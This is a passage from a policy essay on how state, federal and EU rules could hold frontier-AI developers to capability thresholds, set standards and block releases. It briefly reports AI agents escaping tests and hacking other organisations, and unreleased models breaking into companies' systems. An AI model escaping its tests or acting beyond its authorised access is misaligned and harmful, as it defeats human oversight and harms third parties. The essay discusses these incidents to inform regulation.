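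OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It read the requirement as applying only when a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it did not think this model had that ability. It said it was confident it had complied with the law. Fortune reported that California's justice department would not confirm or deny any investigation, and there is no record of a case against OpenAI over the model in available accounts up to early December.

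The dispute shows that an outsider can do much more with a published threshold when a statute backs it. Before SB 53, OpenAI could have treated its own interpretation of its framework as final, but now a judge could decide what the framework required if the attorney general sued.

It's unclear how a judge would read an ambiguous framework. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they also tend to narrowly interpret laws that impose penalties, which would help it. A framework is neither a contract nor a statute, although SB 53 gives it some of the force of a statute. If courts read frameworks narrowly, companies would have a reason to leave them unclear.

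European officials have moved more visibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. The investigations could open in December or January. On the record, a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

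These would be the first formal cases of their kind, and they may depend on whether the AI Act applies, since it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Each side has an argument, because the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but an agent that breaks out of a laboratory test was not supposed to be in those conditions.

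California's law is clearer on this point because it requires a company's framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. A developer that promised in its framework to monitor its agents during tests, and then failed to, could be liable in California even if it had released nothing.

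No reported European concern involves a company releasing a model that had crossed the company's own capability threshold, so the record gives little evidence of how either system would handle that case. It does suggest that regulators find it easier to begin with a case in which a company was hacked than with one in which a test score is disputed.

### Do these laws reward vague promises?

Two developers could have equally risky models but make different promises. One follows xAI's example and promises not to release a model that answers 5% or more of the restricted questions on a particular test. The other promises to "appropriately mitigate" serious risks. If both models answer 6% of the questions and both companies release them, the first has plainly broken its framework under SB 53, while the second can argue that its safeguards were appropriate. This gives the first company a legal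 reason to remove the number from its framework.

The same reasoning applies to the level of the threshold, since a company that sets its threshold at 95 is less likely to break its own rule than one that sets it at 60. The most serious objection to holding companies to thresholds they write is that the penalty falls on those that promised the most.

Some evidence suggests that not all companies have responded this way. When OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the new laws, it kept its High cyber threshold almost word for word. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing looks suspicious, but Anthropic gave other reasons and had already put its legal commitments in a separate document. It is too early to tell how much lawyers will change these texts over several years, especially if a state wins a case.

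*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November, defends the general approach. It starts from the premise that AI changes too quickly for legislators to be confident about detailed rules, but that waiting could expose people to serious harm. Because the companies have much of the expertise, the law lets them design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose their evidence. Public bodies then check their claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned, proposed this combination before SB 53 passed.

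On this view, a weak threshold is useful information. Once every large developer has to publish its threshold, legislators can compare the frameworks, see which companies set no number, and use that evidence to write stricter rules. A company that removed a firm promise would have to publish its reasons. A law that fixed the wrong number in 2025 might have been harder to correct.

This reply is persuasive about why a legislature might begin with SB 53, but less persuasive about how well the act works now. The act already relies on trust, while most of the verification is still to come. Singer and colleagues call it a "critical first step" and say that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government hears about enough serious incidents. They treat the level of detail in frameworks as an open question. The objection depends on that question, because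 an auditor can verify very little in a framework without a measurable threshold.

Some of the report's contributors have since moved into jobs that its subject affects. One writer now works at Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the companies' reports, and an adviser now works at OpenAI. They finished their work on the report before moving, and its argument doesn't depend on their neutrality.

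California could require every threshold to be measurable, as the Code of Practice does, without choosing one itself. Each company would have to name the test, the score that meets the threshold, and what will happen if a model reaches that score. A developer that commits to a number would then no longer be at a disadvantage to one that stays vague. New York's office may be able to require some of this through its rules. A measurable threshold could still be far too high, and none of the three state laws lets the attorney general reject it for that reason.

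### Why Anthropic keeps two documents

Anthropic separated its ambitious statements from its legal duties. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the act's requirements. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Anthropic explained that the policy would set out what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

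Keeping the Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the statutory framework has an obvious legal advantage. If they were one document, Anthropic could be penalized for breaking any firm commitment in the policy, and its lawyers would have good reason to soften or cut those commitments. With two documents, Anthropic can set ambitious goals in the voluntary policy and promise in the statutory framework only what it is sure it can deliver. It can also revise the voluntary policy without checking each time whether it has changed a legal duty.

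The law may have improved Anthropic's coverage in at least one respect. Unlike the Responsible Scaling Policy's thresholds, the compliance framework addresses cyberattacks. California includes them in its definition of catastrophic risk, so a company can't choose to leave them out of its legal framework.

The drawback is that an outsider can easily mistake one document for the other. Someone who reads in the Responsible Scaling Policy that the board must approve certain Risk Reports might assume that California enforces this requirement, but it probably doesn't unless the compliance framework also includes it.

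A court might not fully accept the separation either. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, which is a fair description of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The attorney general could argue that a company can't avoid the act by giving its stricter protocols another name. OpenAI may be more exposed to this argument, because it describes its older framework as the foundation of the one it wrote for the new laws.

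Even if Anthropic won that argument, the ban on misleading statements would still apply to the voluntary document, because the ban covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. Suppose Anthropic added a strict cyber threshold to the Responsible Scaling Policy, released a model above that threshold and told the public that it had followed the policy. California could penalise the company for the false statement, but perhaps not for the release.

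## Should governments set the threshold and approve the release?

No official in California, New York or Illinois has to approve a frontier model before its developer releases it. A government that wanted that kind of control could set the threshold, test the model and block the release, which are three powers that people often treat as one.

A regulator could have the power to set the threshold, run the tests, or block the release without having the other two. If it set Heron's threshold at 60 hacking exercises but left the testing to the developer, it would have to trust the reported score of 57. If it ran its own test and got 64 but had no power to act, it could only tell the company. If it could block a release but had no threshold, it would have to use the company's or decide case by case.

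Britain has a government body that tests AI models, but no law requires companies to give it access. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies four separate gaps: acceptable risk, legal access to models, safety evidence before release, and the power to stop a release.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of splitting these powers badly. American aviation regulators set the threshold, which allows a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. But they delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who rated a failure of the plane's new flight-control software as less than catastrophic, so the strictest limit did not apply to it. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

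The power to block also depends on what happens when officials do nothing. A 1938 American law let a company sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 and 1961, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. Doctors abroad then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, and in 1962 Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's approval. When approval is required, a slow regulator no longer lets dangerous products through by default, but it does hold up safe ones.

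### The federal review and its secret terms

The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret on 6 October, when Gold reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) that Democrats were demanding answers. There is no available account of its publication since then.

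The final terms are therefore not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the government has its own threshold, how long it takes to review a model, or what it asks a company to do after a bad result. Because the framework is voluntary, a developer can presumably decline the review or ignore the findings, though one that wants government contracts might hesitate.

Officials have a good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer could train its model on them and a terrorist might learn from them. That reason doesn't apply to the deadline or the consequences of failing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen a presidential order on AI, objects to relying on "institutional faith" where people could have verifiable evidence. A secret review requires people to take a good deal on faith. It may still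 change a release if the company listens to what officials tell it in private, but nobody else can use the review's threshold to judge the company.

### What the Senate considered

In September 2026 a group of senators discussed a compulsory system based on a "duty of care", a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a proposal to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking such steps. Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) reports that the negotiators also discussed a role for federal courts. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws.

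A duty of care sets no threshold, so officials, and perhaps later a judge, would have had to decide whether selling Heron with a score of 57 and its existing safeguards was reasonable. The override could also have left the public worse off, because a state law that a company must follow today may protect people better than a vague federal duty that nobody has yet enforced.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, raised both problems in a letter to Senate leaders that many other organisations signed. The signatories wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set binding standards and require independent audits. They also wanted states to remain free to go further than Congress.

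Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the talks had stalled by 29 September. That day, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, a mandatory-review bill, by unanimous consent. A single objection defeats such a request, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas objected. Belmore reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026) that Warner promised to keep trying but expected Congress to be away until after the November elections.

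Cruz blocked an attempt to pass the bill through a faster procedure, so the Senate has not voted on the bill itself. There is no available record of further action on it by early December. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January, so Warner would then have to reintroduce it.

He may get a better hearing next year, after Democrats take over the majority in January. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that even an industry coalition, Chamber of Progress, wants Congress to act. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published principles that include a federal role in testing (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, Roll Call, 2026). But any bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

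### Amodei, Microsoft and an unsigned plan

Two companies that would be subject to such a law have asked for one. In his November essay, Amodei proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and "pacing the frontier". Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

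These limits would apply before any release decision. That makes sense given the accidents of 2026, when unreleased models broke into other companies' systems and a government that controlled only releases would have had no release to block.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government tests of the most advanced models before release. Governments would also set the safety standards and limit autonomous AI research more tightly as the risk grows.

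A government can require developers to test a model without requiring the model to pass. Microsoft says that test results should "inform decisions about what may proceed", which leaves open whether a model that fails must stay off the market. It wants legislatures to authorise a series of increasingly strong measures in advance. Officials could start by requesting more information or imposing conditions on deployment, and could go as far as restricting a developer's access to computing power. Heron's developer would want to know which of these measures a score of 64 would trigger.

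*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short American proposal from November, would have the government define the danger. It names no author. The likeliest source is Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona. In *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (2026), Mills quotes him as comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which is the proposal's main comparison, and calling for "safeguards and independent examiners in these companies, now", which is one of its main ideas. But the quoted remarks don't mention the document, and no available account confirms that he issued it.

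Under this plan, federal scientific, defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish a common hazard scale. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and require specific safeguards at each level. The scale would be modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. A laboratory that works with Ebola needs airtight suits and its own air supply, while one that works with harmless bacteria needs little more than a sink. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels borrow the same idea, but the company decides what each level means.

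Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models and facilities, and would review safeguards while the models were being built. The plan doesn't say whether the examiners could stop a release. Its penalties appear under the heading of military and intelligence AI, so it is unclear what would happen to a developer that sold Heron only to hospitals and ignored the safeguards for the model's level.

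The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps inspectors on site, but it doesn't have this gap because it can order a plant to shut down. It did so in 1987 at the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania, after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. Inspectors would have been much less useful there if they could only have written a report.

*The Frontier Scenario*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes in more detail how the three powers might fit together, using a fictional developer called Unicorn AI. Unicorn writes its own capability thresholds, but a regulator must approve its framework against a federal minimum. Ten to twelve examiners work inside the company. Unicorn gives notice 45 days before it deploys a new model internally, and a separate government team then has 30 days to test a version without safeguards. If the testers find nothing, Unicorn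 may go ahead.

In the story, the examiners find that the model is over Unicorn's own cyber threshold, although Unicorn's tests had put it just below. The lead examiner sends a letter, Unicorn has seven days to propose a remedy, and deployment stops because Unicorn's framework requires it to. The government also has an emergency power for imminent and severe harm that the standards did not foresee, but it doesn't need that power here.

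The design avoids the worst weakness of self-testing without requiring officials to write every threshold. But the dispute stays confidential, so the public has to trust the regulator instead of the company.

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary federal review, August | Terms not public | Government, if the company agrees | Terms not public, but taking part is voluntary |
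| Senate draft, September | Congress, as a general duty of care | The commerce secretary could ask for proof | Yes |
| Amodei, November | Law would set speed limits on self-improving AI | Outside testers and embedded evaluators | Government could block risky training |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, November | Government agencies | Federal examiners | Not stated |
| Microsoft, December | Government, building on industry practice | Government, for the most advanced models | Graduated measures |
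| Americans for Responsible Innovation, fictional case | The company, above a federal minimum | Government, within 30 days | The company's own rule, plus emergency orders |

### From an acceptable risk to a capability threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". They also recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. These positions are compatible because risk thresholds and capability thresholds require different kinds of judgment to set.

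Anyone who sets a risk threshold has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. An expert on computer security has no special authority on these questions. A company that answers them is also weighing its own sales against other people's safety, whereas a regulator acts under a law passed by representatives whom the people at risk can vote out.

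That argument makes regulators better placed than companies, but it doesn't make every government threshold legitimate. An agency that kept its threshold secret would lose much of that advantage. The experts surveyed by Schuett and other colleagues were also lukewarm about leaving the job to governments alone. Koessler and her co-authors suggest adding public consultation, as American nuclear regulators did in the 1980s.

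Since harm is so hard to estimate, Koessler and colleagues would leave the daily decision mostly to a capability threshold and use the risk threshold to help choose it. With invented figures, a regulator and its advisers could do this for Heron as follows:

1. The regulator decides that a model may add no more than one deadly attack on a water system per 1,000 years, or 0.001 a year.
2. Experts build a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to the harm. They estimate that 20 groups a year would attempt such an attack with the model's help.
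3. They estimate how the chance of success rises with the model's score on the hacking exercises, and find the score at which the risk reaches the limit.
4. They work out which safeguards would bring a stronger model back under it.

| Exercises solved | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Expected attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 |
| 60 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.001 |
| 80 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.01 |

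The capability threshold is therefore 60. A model that solved 80 exercises would exceed the limit tenfold, so its safeguards would have to stop nine attempts in ten.

The weak point in this calculation is the estimate of how many groups attempt an attack. If 200 groups a year made the attempt instead of 20, even a model that solved 40 exercises would add 0.002 attacks a year, twice the limit. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. They also warn that a strict limit gives people a reason to produce low estimates, which is a good argument for keeping the developer out of step 2.

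Even so, the exercise lets the townspeople and their representatives argue about the 0.001 while security experts argue about the 20 groups.

### Do regulators know enough?

Critics say officials lack the expertise to approve AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, supports a version of this objection. It says the evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that such a framework needs "do not yet exist", and building them will take years.

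But developers don't have these methods either. If nobody can measure whether a model would escape human control, a company approving its own model is no better informed than a regulator would be, and it stands to profit from a mistaken approval. Governments also know some things that companies don't, particularly about weapons and foreign hackers. The UK institute showed with its Zero Energy network that a public body can build a cyber test as demanding as any the developers have published.

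The objection is much stronger against a law that requires proof of safety for every kind of risk. Officials who had to certify that Heron would never deceive its users could either reject every model or approve every model. A better law would first require models to pass tests for cyber capability, where good tests exist, and require only disclosure and outside study of other risks until someone works out what passing would mean for them.

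### Fixed lines and broad principles

Technical progress can make a threshold written into law outdated. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and each year developers learn to achieve the same capability with half the computing power (an invented rate). After three years, an equally dangerous model would need only an eighth as much computing power, and the law would not cover it. Legislatures are slow to update such thresholds. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

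A legislature can avoid the problem by writing a broad principle, such as a duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic misuse, and letting an agency turn it into detailed rules. The legal economist Louis Kaplow explained in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that a detailed rule takes more effort to write, because someone has to work out the answer in advance, while a broad standard takes more effort to apply, because someone has to work it out in each case. Rules are therefore best for situations that come up often. Millions of drivers need a speed limit, but only a few companies release frontier models, and each new model may raise a problem that nobody anticipated.

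Many people in the field favour some version of this sequence. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that policymakers could encourage companies to revise their risk management methods quickly, as an alternative to imposing detailed regulation or waiting for those methods to mature. Critics could then watch whether the companies list their open questions and eventually answer them, it suggested. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise recommends "establishing consensus safeguards today" and strengthening the rules as capabilities change.

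Companies have reason to like principles, which are harder to break than specific rules. Britain's financial regulator relied heavily on principles before the crash of 2008. The following year its chief executive, Hector Sants, conceded that a principles-based approach doesn't work with people who have no principles. Enforcing broad duties requires a regulator that can look inside the company and is willing to call its conduct unreasonable.

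They also need an end date, or the detailed rules may never come. A statute could impose a general duty at once, give an agency a year to publish a measurable cyber threshold, and require it to review the threshold every year after that. In ARI's fictional case, the regulator draws on its dispute with Unicorn to write a minimum method for cyber tests, and every developer then has 60 days to revise its framework. A decided case seems a better source for such a rule than a legislator's guess.

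### Who would control the regulator?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. In the classic statement of the idea, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

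Large developers could gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford. If a government review cost $20 million, a company with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 20%. Lawmakers can reduce this advantage by covering only very large training runs, as California does, or by paying for the tests from a levy on revenue. It is harder to stop the leading companies from steering the standards. Microsoft wants governments to keep authority over the requirements, but to build on existing industry practice and involve industry experts from the start. Officials will need the help, but a company could use that role to make its own methods compulsory for everyone.

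Resident examiners create a different danger, because people who share an office for years tend to become friends. ARI modelled its examiners on the Federal Reserve supervisors who work inside large banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, what had gone wrong with its supervision before the crash, and he found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks. ARI's description of its examiners as "guests, not overseers" is therefore not reassuring. Its separate testing team, which moves between all the developers, is better protection, and the government could also rotate the examiners.

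Regulatory capture is a reason to design a regulator carefully, but a weak reason to let the developer set the threshold. A developer that sets its own threshold always gets the one it wants, while even a captured regulator might not always agree to it.

### Approval as a political weapon

A government that can block a release can use that power for other purposes. It might hold Heron back until the developer changed the model's answers about the president, or delay one company's launch as a favour to another.

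Political interference has affected drug approvals. In 2011 the US health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA when it was ready to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. In 2013 a federal judge found that politics had driven her decision and ordered the agency to allow the sales. The court corrected the abuse, but only after 16 months, by which time a frontier model might be obsolete.

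An AI law could make such abuse harder by requiring officials to publish their criteria in advance and give written reasons for a refusal, and by letting a release go ahead if they miss their deadline. Courts could also hear urgent appeals within days. The unsigned November plan would limit examiners to national security and keep them out of "content moderation or business decisions". That would help, although officials have often stretched national security to cover other aims. The White House review is secret, and the public can see none of these protections in it.

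Officials may also approve a model they should block, because the army wants it or an election is near. Courts are little help, since the company won't appeal and the people at risk may not know there is anything to challenge.

### Developers in other countries

A government's approval rule doesn't bind developers abroad, but the government can bar them from selling to its citizens without approval. Developers that want those customers will have to comply. But this gives the government little power over a company that publishes its model's weights and may not be looking for customers there.

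Governments can extend their reach by cooperating. Microsoft proposes compatible tests, so that one country could accept another's results and developers wouldn't have to repeat the tests. For this to work, each country's regulator has to earn the others' trust. After the second 737 MAX crash, in March 2019, China and then most other countries grounded the plane before the United States did, because they no longer accepted the American regulator's judgment.

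China is the hardest case for American proposals. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict exports, and he welcomes a new hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents, though a hotline falls far short of a shared threshold. Without a shared threshold, American officials have to consider how much of their developers' lead a review would use up. If the nearest foreign rival were six months behind (again an invented figure), a 30-day review would leave American companies five months ahead, and the government could use the time to repair the flaws that the tests had found. A year-long review would let the rival release a comparable model first, with safeguards of its own choosing.
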